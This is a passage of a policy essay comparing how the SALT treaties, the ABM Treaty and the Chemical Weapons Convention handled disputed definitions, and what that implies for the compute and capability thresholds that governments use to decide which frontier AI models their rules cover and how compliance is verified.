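American and Soviet negotiators spent much of the 1970s arguing about which missiles were "heavy" and which bombers could reach the other country. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements on offensive weapons and a separate treaty on missile defences. The negotiators left the disputed word undefined in one case, and in others they named the weapons or wrote a general definition. The Chemical Weapons Convention later combined a general definition with a list.

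### SALT I and the SS-19

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting construction of new launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones. The Americans wanted the ban on conversion because of missiles like the SS-9, then the largest in the Soviet arsenal, according to a history of the talks from the Aerospace Corporation (2021).

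The agreement doesn't define "light" or "heavy" ICBMs. The Americans asked for a common definition, but the Soviet delegation refused, so the American delegation announced its own on the day of signing. It would treat an ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service on either side. The Soviet delegation made clear that it did not agree with this definition, which Nuclear Threat Initiative's *SALT I* lists among the unilateral statements.

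The two governments did agree that, among the main missiles in service, the SS-9 was heavy and the smaller SS-11 was light, much as parties A and B agreed about the six original models. Then the Soviet Union began replacing SS-11s with the SS-19, which was heavy by the American statement but light in the Soviet view. The SS-19 was about 50% larger than the SS-11 by volume, and the difference was greater in throw-weight, which is the weight of a missile's warheads and the equipment that releases and protects them. Data exchanged for the START I treaty of 1991 listed throw-weights of 1,200 kg for the SS-11, 4,350 kg for the SS-19 and 8,800 kg for the SS-18, the successor to the SS-9.

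The United States complained in early 1975 but did not call the missile a violation. According to a State Department report in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), it complained to stress how much the distinction between light and heavy missiles mattered. Some in Congress were angrier, because officials had led them to believe that the American statement would control the size of Soviet missiles. Sidney Graybeal, who had handled such disputes for the United States, told the senators that unilateral statements "cannot be relied upon to influence the Soviets".

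The United States declared that it would consider mobile ICBM launchers inconsistent with the objectives of SALT I. According to an article in the files of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the Soviet SS-20, on its mobile launchers, violated this declaration but not SALT I itself.

Better drafting might not have helped. Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* links the undefined terms to Soviet weapons that were in development or about to be tested. If the Soviet Union already planned to deploy the SS-19, it would have rejected any definition that classed the missile as heavy. The Americans may have had to choose between a launcher freeze without a definition and no agreement. They also accepted few limits on new designs. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office notes that SALT I did not limit the modernization of existing weapons.

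Both sides agreed not to increase the dimensions of missile silos by more than 10 to 15 percent. That number still left some doubt about how much a silo's volume could grow, because a silo is roughly a cylinder and its volume depends on its depth and the square of its diameter.

| Change to the silo | Increase in volume |
|---|---|
| 15 percent deeper | 15 percent |
| 15 percent wider | 1.15² − 1 = 32 percent |
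| 15 percent deeper and wider | 1.15³ − 1 = 52 percent |

A government that thought the limit applied to each dimension of a silo separately would allow more than one to be increased, while a government that thought only one dimension could be increased would not. SALT II replaced the limit with a 32 percent cap on the increase in a silo's volume, regardless of which dimensions changed.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

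The United States took its complaint about the SS-19 to the Standing Consultative Commission, a body the two governments had set up in December 1972 to discuss compliance. Each government sent a commissioner and advisers to private meetings in Geneva at least twice a year. There was no judge, so the two sides could settle a dispute only by agreeing.

The Commission did fairly well at settling disputes over facts when the rule was clear. In 1973 American intelligence found new Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design, which would have violated SALT I if they were meant to hold missiles. The Soviet side said they were launch-control centres. The Americans gathered more intelligence, came to the same conclusion, and closed the matter in 1977.

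Detailed procedures also helped. The Commission had specified how and by when each country had to dismantle the old launchers it was replacing. By early 1976 the Soviet Union had to dismantle 51, and before the Americans could complain, it admitted that work on 41 of them was late. It promised to finish by 1 June and agreed that no more submarines with replacement launchers would begin sea trials until then. It kept both promises, and the two countries didn't have to argue about what "dismantled" meant.

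The two sides sometimes settled a dispute by changing the disputed object. The United States put shelters of about 2,700 square feet over missile silos during construction work. It said the shelters kept out the weather, but the Soviet Union thought they might be deliberate concealment. The United States cut the shelters' size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979, without admitting that it had broken the rule against concealment. A developer could similarly remove a disputed model's hacking ability before release, and two governments might then not need to agree on whether the original version was covered.

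But the Commission couldn't settle what "heavy" meant, and after some discussion it left the SS-19 to the SALT II negotiators. A November 1975 paper, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, still listed the definition of a heavy ICBM as unresolved.

Graybeal thought definitions could also be too precise. The treaty on missile defences prohibited testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", meaning as an anti-ballistic missile weapon. He argued that a numerical limit would have encouraged the other side to design around it. The vaguer wording let the Americans challenge the use of a Soviet radar that seemed to be tracking incoming missiles, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. The Soviets denied having tested the radar in an ABM mode, so the two governments reached an acceptable result without agreeing on whether the treaty had been broken.

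### SALT II: a missile as the measure

SALT II, signed in June 1979, finally defined a heavy ICBM. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* defines it as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM deployed by either country at signing. An accompanying statement names the SS-19 as that missile. The SS-19 therefore counted as light, as the Soviet Union had wanted, and the United States got a shared rule for anything larger.

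The treaty's text doesn't give the SS-19's weight, but analysts can still compare other missiles with it. Suppose American analysts overestimate every missile's weight by 10 percent. If the SS-19 weighs 100 units and a new missile weighs 95, they will estimate 110 and 104.5, and still correctly class the new missile as light. If the treaty had set a limit of 100 units instead, they would have wrongly accused the Soviet Union of building a heavy missile.

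A more precise rule still led to a dispute. SALT II allowed each country one new type of ICBM. A missile counted as new if, among other things, its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent from an existing type's. The Reagan administration later accused the Soviet Union of testing a second new type, the SS-25, which the Soviet government called a modernised SS-13. The two governments agreed on the 5 percent rule but disagreed about the SS-13's throw-weight.

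### SALT II: a list of bombers

The negotiators mostly identified bombers by name. They also recorded which Soviet and American names referred to the same aircraft, to make clear that the Tupolev-95 was the bomber Americans called the Bear.

| Aircraft | How SALT II treated it |
|---|---|
| American B-52 and B-1 | heavy bombers, by name |
| Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev | heavy bombers, by name |
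| Tupolev-142, for hunting submarines | not a heavy bomber in its current form, by name |
| 31 Myasishchev aircraft used as tankers | the Soviet Union had to alter them visibly to show that they couldn't do a heavy bomber's job |
| Types equipped for long-range cruise missiles or air-launched ballistic missiles | heavy bombers |
| Future types that could do the job of a listed bomber at least as well | heavy bombers, under criteria still to be agreed |

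With the list, both governments classified their existing aircraft the same way. They also exchanged totals, and on the day of signing the United States declared 573 heavy bombers and the Soviet Union 156. The United States didn't rely on the Soviet figures to check compliance, according to Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (2021). But an agreed set of figures would have helped both governments apply the rules consistently, because if they had counted the same airfield and got different totals, they would have known to compare their rules.

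The clause on future types was much weaker than the agreed list. It left the criteria for a bomber's "mission" to the Standing Consultative Commission, so the two governments did not yet have a working rule for new aircraft. In September 1979, Graybeal said that American officials had found it hard to agree on criteria among themselves and hadn't yet tried to negotiate them with the Soviet Union.

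To distinguish aircraft that looked nearly the same, SALT II required "functionally related observable differences", which were features visible to satellites that showed whether an aircraft could do a particular job. A lack of bomb-bay doors would count, because a tanker without them couldn't easily drop bombs, but a painted stripe would not, because it wouldn't affect what the tanker could do. For existing types of heavy bomber, the treaty accepted any visible external difference between those that carried long-range cruise missiles and those that didn't. The United States later added rounded fairings to the wing roots of the B-52Gs that carried these missiles so that Soviet satellites could recognise them.

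### The Backfire

American and Soviet negotiators couldn't agree on how to classify the Tupolev-22M, which Americans called the Backfire. The Soviet Union said it was a medium-range bomber. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tu-22M Backfire (Tupolev)* describes it as intended for attacks in Europe and Asia but potentially able to reach the United States. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought it could reach the United States if it had a probe for refuelling in flight, according to Air Force Magazine (2015).

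Backfire production was large enough to matter. At 30 a year, the Soviet Union could have built 195 Backfires in the six and a half years before the treaty was due to expire. That is more than all its declared heavy bombers, and nearly 9 percent of the 2,250 missile launchers and bombers that the treaty would eventually have allowed each country.

Two days before the signing, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev gave President Carter a written statement. In it, the Soviet Union promised not to give the Backfire the ability to reach the United States, including by refuelling it in flight, and not to increase its rate of production. Brezhnev confirmed that the rate would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States considered these promises essential to the treaty.

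The Soviet Union maintained that the Backfire wasn't a heavy bomber, while the United States thought it might be one but agreed not to count it in return for promises about its range and production. This resembles the agreements Sunstein described, in which people accept a result for different reasons.

The Soviet promise about Backfire production didn't satisfy the treaty's critics. A press column preserved by the CIA, *Reckless Concession* (1976), had already called the Soviet claim that the Backfire was not a heavy bomber "brazen". It pointed to the less capable Bison, the American name for the Myasishchev, which SALT II later listed as heavy. Croker (2012) concludes that the United States had in practice conceded the Backfire's classification, and describes the aircraft as one of the treaty opponents' favourite issues. Later, concern that production had passed 30 a year prompted a CIA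 study, *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR*. But analysts could at least investigate a promise about production without first deciding what a heavy bomber was.

SALT II never came into force. President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but each government said it would observe the treaty as long as the other did. President Reagan ended that policy in 1986, accusing the Soviet Union of violations and of showing too little restraint. The definitions had helped the two rivals keep some limits for about seven years, but they weren't enough to sustain those limits once trust was lost.

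### The ABM Treaty: one text, two readings

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union had adopted the same text, but in 1985 the Reagan administration decided that the treaty permitted tests that most people had thought it banned.

Article V of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile land launchers. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Under Agreed Statement D, if either country created a system based on "other physical principles", such as lasers, the two would discuss specific limits on it.

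On the traditional reading, a laser that could shoot down missiles was an ABM system because of what it did, and the word "currently" showed that the three components were only the ones in use in 1972. On the new reading, those components were part of the definition, so Article V didn't apply to lasers. Only Agreed Statement D covered them, and it restricted deployment but not development or testing.

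| Activity with a laser defence | Traditional reading | 1985 reading |
|---|---|---|
| Test a fixed, land-based system at an agreed range | allowed | allowed |
| Test a system in space | banned | allowed |
| Deploy a system | banned unless both countries agree | banned unless both countries agree |

Supporters of the new reading argued that Agreed Statement D would have been unnecessary if the main articles already covered lasers. Defenders of the traditional reading replied that the statement was meant for fixed, land-based systems, which the treaty allowed the two countries to develop and test.

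The difference had little practical importance until the United States started its Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that included space-based weapons. For thirteen years, the two readings had led to the same verdict on nearly everything either country was likely to do. The shared text had hidden the difference between them, just as six matching verdicts hid the difference between A's rule and B's.

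The Standing Consultative Commission didn't settle this dispute. The Soviet Union rejected the new reading, but American politics had more effect. The Reagan administration said it considered the new reading correct but would keep its programme within the traditional one. Congress then restricted funding for tests that went beyond the traditional reading. The Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

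This is a serious problem for the idea that a shared definition is enough. Both governments had the same words, and one changed its view of whether they allowed tests in space after it became interested in doing them. A more explicit definition would probably have helped, since "including systems based on lasers" would have been hard to read in two ways. But the negotiators would have had to anticipate every relevant technology or rely on a general phrase that a later government could reinterpret.

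### The Chemical Weapons Convention: a definition and a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, instead covers new inventions by classing every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon by default. A chemical is exempt only if it is meant for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this test the *general purpose criterion*. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

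The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. They determine which chemicals governments must declare and which plants the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects regularly. The rules are strictest for Schedule 1.

| Chemical and use | On a schedule? | A chemical weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin for filling shells | yes | yes |
| A small amount of sarin for testing gas masks | yes | no |
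| Phosgene for making plastics | yes | no |
| Chlorine for treating water | no | no |
| Chlorine for attacking a town | no | yes |
| A newly invented nerve agent for attacking people | no | yes |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion defines chemical weapons by their intended use. Unlike a list, it can cover a chemical that nobody had invented when governments signed, and it can distinguish between two uses of the same substance. But inspectors can't see intentions, and a factory manager filling in a declaration needs a more definite rule, such as the one requiring a plant to declare a Schedule 3 chemical if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year.

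The Novichok nerve agents show how the two parts work together. When attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, no Novichok was on a schedule, but the convention already banned the agent because it counted as a chemical weapon under the criterion. The convention's members agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

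Governments that share both parts still sometimes disagree. The OPCW has found that chlorine was probably used as a weapon in Syria, and Syria and Russia rejected its findings. That dispute was mostly about facts. A dispute about meaning arose in 2002, after Russian forces pumped a powerful anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre to end a siege and more than 100 hostages died. Some governments doubted that this was permitted law enforcement. The convention's members took until 2021 to decide, over Russia's objections, that using such chemicals as an aerosol is not consistent with law enforcement. Unlike the commissioners in Geneva, they can outvote a government that disagrees.

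### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI changes faster than missiles did, so a committee that meets twice a year and needs everyone's consent would fall behind. The SS-19 dispute took about four years to settle, from the American complaint in 1975 to the signing of SALT II. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls 3-fold a year, it falls 81-fold (3^4) in that time. SALT II allowed each country only one new type of ICBM in six and a half years, whereas about 40 AI models reached GPT-5's level on Epoch's index within a year of its release.

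Missiles were also easy to see. Each country could count the other's silos by satellite, and each had to flight-test a new missile many times before relying on it, usually where the other could watch. Nobody can photograph a model's weights, and a developer can copy or retrain a model without visible signs, though governments may find other ways to check training. Two versions of a model, one with safeguards against hacking and one without, have no visible difference comparable to different wings.

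But AI models are easier to examine than Soviet missiles were. The United States could never get an SS-19 to weigh, while any government can test a model that is on sale. Many AI companies also want people to know how capable their models are, whereas the Soviet Union treated secrecy as a national asset. These advantages help less before models are released, when governments most need to judge them.

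Arms control treaties could also tolerate more errors than an agreement to test every frontier model before release. SALT II limited each side's total launchers and bombers, so leaving out the Soviet Backfire bomber changed the balance by a few percent, and the two governments could leave the dispute unresolved for years. With a testing agreement, a week's dispute over one model might be enough to break the agreement, because it covers every model.

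The general purpose criterion would need changes too. A government can use up a tonne of chlorine for a permitted purpose, but a model that finds flaws in software works the same way for defenders and attackers, and a well-meaning developer can't control what every customer intends. An AI version of the criterion would probably have to be based on what a model can do rather than what its developer wants it for. Companies could still use the list to see which models to report.

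SALT II's comparison with a named missile looks easier to copy. Governments could cover any model that scores higher than a named reference model tested in the same laboratory. Suppose government A's test harness lowers every score by 10% and government B's doesn't. A new model that scores 75 for B will score 67.5 for A, so they would disagree about whether a fixed threshold of 70 covers it. If they instead used a reference model that scores 74 for B and 66.6 for A, both would cover the new model. This works only if the harness affects both models in much the same way, which isn't always true. The reference model's developer would also have to keep it available after withdrawing it from sale.

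The treaty's rule on multiple warheads could also help with harnesses. Once either country had tested a type of missile with several independently targeted warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, whatever it carried. Governments could agree that if a model passes the threshold in any recognised harness, all copies of it are covered. They would then have no reason to argue about GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, because the higher one would count. They would still need to decide when a retrained copy becomes a different model, and the SS-25 suggests that even a 5 percent rule might not settle that.

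## When must the rule itself be shared, and what lies in between?

The American and Soviet governments had no judge to decide whether the SS-19 was a heavy missile, but courts have long handled disputes between buyers and sellers who used the same word for different things and found out only when the goods arrived.

### Two ships and some old hens

In *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), an English court considered the sale of 125 bales of Indian cotton, due to arrive on the ship *Peerless* from Bombay. Two ships of that name had left Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyers said they had meant the October ship and refused the cotton the seller offered from the December one. Cotton prices swung widely during the American Civil War, so two months could matter a lot. The court ruled for the buyers without giving reasons. Lawyers usually read the case to mean there was no contract, because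 nothing in the agreement showed which ship was meant.

A list of names doesn't guarantee agreement either, because two things can share a name, as the two ships called *Peerless* did. Suppose governments A and B promise to hold back model V, but its developer has October and December versions that are both called V. A careful list would identify the exact version, perhaps with a code computed from the file of weights. The SALT II negotiators took a similar precaution when they recorded which American and Soviet names referred to the same bomber.

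*Frigaliment Importing Co. v B.N.S. International Sales Corp.* (1960) was a dispute over the meaning of a general word, "chicken". A Swiss company ordered frozen chicken from a New York seller in two sizes, 1½ to 2 pounds and 2½ to 3 pounds. Many of the larger birds were old hens, suitable for stewing. The buyer said that "chicken" meant a young bird for broiling or frying, while the seller said it meant any chicken that met the contract's requirements for weight and quality.

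The smaller birds qualified under both definitions, because old hens don't come in that size. The buyer argued that since the small birds had to be young, the large ones must be too. Judge Henry Friendly didn't accept this, and he was surely right. The buyer's mistake is the same as concluding that A and B have the same rule because they classify models P to U the same way.

Friendly looked for evidence outside the two companies' private intentions. The contract mentioned government inspection, and federal regulations classed stewing hens as chickens. The price also suggested hens, because the seller was charging 33 cents a pound for the larger birds when young ones cost 35 to 37 cents, and would have lost money by supplying young ones. Witnesses from the trade disagreed about the word. Friendly ruled against the buyer because it had not proved its narrower meaning.

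If A and B had promised to test "frontier models" and then disagreed about V, a court that followed *Raffles* might find that they had never agreed about V, so neither had broken a promise. A court that followed *Frigaliment* would look at technical standards and at what each side got from the deal, and might then hold one of them to the other's definition. Either ruling would come after the disputed model had appeared, and if its weights were already public, nobody could recall it.

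American contract law also deals with a party that knew about the difference and kept quiet. If B knew that A took "frontier" to include V, and A didn't know that B took it to exclude V, A's meaning generally prevails. Governments could write this principle into an agreement even without a court. Each would then have a reason to speak up when it noticed a mismatch.

### Planning

Developers have to make some decisions before training starts, such as how to protect the weights from theft and what records to keep about the training data. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a government can hardly expect a developer to manage its training data in a certain way if the developer learns only after deployment that the rule applies. Someone could also steal a dangerous model before anyone has tested it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives this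 risk as one reason governments use compute as a stand-in for capability.

A compute threshold works well here. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run begins. Those whose estimate is below the threshold should keep monitoring their compute use in case the total rises.

With a capability threshold, a developer can only forecast before training whether its model will be covered. Suppose secure storage costs $5 million if arranged before training and $20 million if arranged in a hurry afterwards. If the chance of being covered is *q*, waiting costs $20 million × *q* on average, so the developer should prepare early whenever *q* is above one-quarter. A developer that expects a cyber score between 60 and 75, and knows that B's pass mark is 70, can put *q* at about one-third and prepare. If the pass mark is secret,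 the developer has little basis for choosing. A designation is even harder to plan for, because the developer learns of it only when the authority decides.

But the two governments don't need the *same* rule for this. A developer can plan for A's compute threshold and B's cyber test together if both are public, much as companies deal with several tax codes. A single rule would save it money, but it only needs rules it can read and apply before training.

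### Verification

What B has to check depends on what A promised. If A promised to keep V off its market, B can check by trying to buy access to V there. If A promised to hold back every model above 10^26 FLOP, B also has to find out whether A has left a model off the list, which requires measuring compute.

Governments aren't well prepared for this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware-based ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of compute. The EU, the UK and the United States (under an order it has since revoked) have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

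An inspector could already use cloud companies' billing records to estimate the most computation a training run could have done on rented chips. For model X, the records would show that the original run used 25,000 chips for 80 days, or 48 million chip-hours. At their peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, the chips could have done at most 1.73 × 10^26 operations. The run exceeded 10^26 FLOP if the chips averaged more than 58 percent of their peak speed. The developer estimates 50 percent, but an inspector couldn't confirm that from the billing records, which also leave out any training on the developer's own machines.

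A meter inside each chip would give a better answer. In one design that Ansari describes, each chip has about 10,000 small security blocks that reduce an allowance as the chip works. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most about 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development. He cites an estimate that such mechanisms might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, or five and a half to eight years in all. H100s already contain counters that record operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and someone determined to cheat could probably interfere with them.

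Belfield describes a simpler check for secret training runs. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be busy with an undeclared run. Suppose a data centre's operator reports 10,000 idle chips but is secretly training on 1,000 of them. If the auditor tests 30 at random, the chance of picking none of the busy ones is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. The auditor learns only whether a chip is in use, so the developer can keep its work private.

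None of these devices can determine which operations count. A perfect meter would record the compute that X's developer used for reward models, but whether to include it depends on the rule. So A and B need the same counting rule, and the inspector needs records of what each job was for. Their thresholds can differ, though. If A set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and B at 5 × 10^25, both could still rely on one inspector's figure for X.

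### Enforcement

The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The limit is the higher of the two, so it is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests were about safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

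A company facing a large fine will want to argue in court that its model was never covered. The court then needs a standard it can apply to the evidence, and "one of the most capable models" may not be enough. But it needs only the standard in its own law, so the EU can fine a company for breaking the AI Act however California defines covered models.

The standard doesn't have to settle every case in advance, either. Once the Commission designates a model, everyone knows it is covered. The company can still argue that the Commission used the wrong criteria or ignored evidence. That requires the law to specify who decides and on what grounds, but not to set an exact threshold.

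Governments can't fine each other, so enforcement between them works differently. If government B releases model V untested, government A's main remedy is to stop keeping its own side of the agreement. A will want to show other governments that B broke the agreement first, which is easy if the agreement names V. If the agreement only mentions "frontier models", B can reply that V isn't one, and A needs either a shared rule or a referee both accept.

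### What a full specification costs

A complete shared definition would help with all three tasks, but it could take a long time to negotiate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the American think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks for frontier AI, including six state bills, the EU's code of practice and the Seoul commitments. The frameworks share four basic duties: to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. They differ in their definitions and scope, and CSIS observes that such details have often been serious obstacles to legislation.

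Several of the disagreements would matter for a capability threshold. All the American bills cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. The EU adds large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The current American bills also define a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU counts disrupted infrastructure and environmental damage as serious harm. Two governments that wanted one list of dangerous abilities would have to agree on which harms to cover before choosing the tests.

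The threshold may go out of date while they negotiate. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start of 18 months of talks would take about 1.9 × 10^25 by the signing. Meanwhile, the compute used to train frontier systems has been growing. Ansari cites an estimate that it has doubled about every six months, which would multiply it by ten in 20 months.

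Developers can also design their models around an exact threshold. Suppose a developer cuts a planned run from 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP to 9.9 × 10^25 to stay below the threshold. If the cyber score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the cut lowers the model's score by 10 × log₁₀(1.05/0.99), or about 0.26 points. The developer avoids the duties, although the model is practically as dangerous. A vaguer rule would be harder to design around but would lead to more disputes afterwards.

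### The EU's presumption

The AI Act sets a compute threshold that developers can apply themselves and lets the Commission correct the result. Two invented models illustrate the procedure. T, from the original six, took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores only 41 on the cyber test. Y, a new model distilled from a much larger one, took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 80.

The extra duties depend on whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which would be hard for a developer to judge. The presumption at 10^25 FLOP, set out on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, gives the developer a number to apply instead. T is therefore in the class at the start, and Y isn't.

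T's developer has to notify the Commission, but can argue that T should be an exception. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer could try to show that T isn't among the most advanced models, using actual or forecast benchmark results and details of how it trained T. A comparison with P, which scores 88 on the cyber test, might help. The burden of proof is on the developer, and it can't meet that burden by pointing to good safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

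If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first let the developer respond to a draft decision. It must also give reasons for its final decision. T's developer must meet the systemic-risk duties while it waits. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end when the developer learns of the decision.

The Commission can designate Y as part of the class, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientists. The panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission can also designate a model that should have been notified and wasn't, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*.

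An annex to the Act sets out the criteria for designation. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, they include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. Bommasani and colleagues mention others, including benchmark results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. The European Commission's FAQ adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Y's score of 80 would count in favour of designation and its low compute against, but the annex doesn't specify how much weight each criterion should get.

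According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, Y's developer could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to be public yet, though it is hard to be certain. Without one, a foreign government can read the rule but can't easily find out whether the Commission has exempted T or designated Y.

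The Commission can change the 10^25 figure when the technology changes, and it can add benchmarks. It has said it might introduce additional thresholds. The level of capability meant by the underlying phrase about the most advanced models can change without any amendment, since the Commission doesn't think the phrase refers to a fixed level.

The 27 member states therefore share the compute threshold as a rule, but for T and Y they share only the Commission's decisions. The annex is in between. All 27 governments can read it, but two of them might weigh its criteria differently and disagree about Y. This causes little trouble inside the EU because only the Commission decides. It would cause more if the EU and Japan adopted the same annex and each designated models separately.

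The presumption is particularly useful for coordination because it provides a default verdict. Before the Commission has looked at T, anyone who knows its training compute knows that the systemic-risk duties apply. A later decision can correct the default, but people can act without waiting for it.

However, the open-ended power to designate can leave developers unsure whether their models are covered. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a "flexible yet uncertain legal category" rather than resolving the uncertainty. Y's developer could follow every published number and still be surprised by a designation. It could at least read the criteria and challenge the decision, which the developer of a model in the secret American framework may not be able to do.

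### California's yearly review

California has no designation procedure. Each developer decides for itself whether the law applies to it, and the state may have to challenge that decision later. Bommasani and colleagues warn that this can go badly. They cite an earlier AI policy in New York that also let companies decide whether they were covered, and compliance was poor.

The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year. It has to consider recent evidence, input from companies, academics, open-source developers and others, and the thresholds in federal law and international standards. It can recommend a new number or a different measure. Bommasani and colleagues had urged policymakers to make both changes possible, since a measure can become obsolete as well as a number.

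The department could recommend, for example, that the state keep compute as a first filter and add a capability test. But that would make it harder for developers to know before training whether they were covered, which the department also has to consider. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) includes the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

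Even with a yearly review, changing the threshold could take another year. Suppose the department uses its first report, due by 1 January 2027, to recommend lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the legislature agrees in September 2027, and the change takes effect in January 2028. V, at 7 × 10^25 FLOP, would have no duties under the law until then, a full year after the department identified the problem. The European Commission could designate a model like V without changing any law.

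California, New York and Illinois coordinate almost entirely through a shared rule. The three states use mostly the same text, but no official can decide for all three whether a model is covered, and each state reviews its definition separately. They could keep the text from diverging by reviewing it jointly and introducing the same amendment in each legislature. To agree on which models are covered as well, they could accept one state's ruling on any disputed model.

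### A public screen and a confidential test

Governments that want to keep their tests secret could still share a public compute threshold for deciding which models to test. Bommasani and colleagues think compute thresholds may work best in this role, as an easy-to-apply first filter. Suppose A and B agree that a joint laboratory will run a confidential cyber test on every model above the threshold, and that both will cover any model that scores 70 or more. The table applies this arrangement to the eight invented models with scores (P to W) and to Y.

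| Screen | Models that the laboratory tests | Models it finds above the pass mark | Models above the pass mark that it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 4 | P, Q, R | V, Y |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 | P, Q, R, V | Y |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 | P, Q, R, V | Y |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 9 | P, Q, R, V, Y | none |

If the screen is lowered from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25, the laboratory runs two more tests and finds V. To find Y as well, it has to test every model in the example, including U, which scores 30. The laboratory would probably run fewer tests if the screen stayed at 5 × 10^25 and either government could submit a smaller model that worried it, much as the EU's scientific panel can raise an alert about one.

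Under this design, A and B share the screen as a rule and the laboratory's result as a verdict. Neither has to reveal its own secret tests to the other. The developers of T and U know they will normally be left alone, so the screen partly answers the objection that nobody can prepare for a secret test. The developer of S knows the laboratory will test its model, but not what the test will contain.

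A common screen would be less useful to the two governments if each then ran its own confidential test. They would know which models to discuss, but could still reach different verdicts on V. B might also suspect A of giving its own companies' models lower scores than they deserved. A joint laboratory would prevent the conflicting verdicts, and would help ease the suspicion if officials from both governments could watch the tests.

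The governments would also have to decide what happens before the result arrives. If A and B both hold back every model above the screen until the laboratory has finished, each knows from the first day what the other has promised to do. They can then reach the two-thirds confidence they needed in the earlier game, provided they trust each other to keep the promise. S and W would be delayed needlessly, perhaps by a month. If the governments instead let models go on sale during the test, the developers would lose nothing, but V could be public before anyone knew its score.
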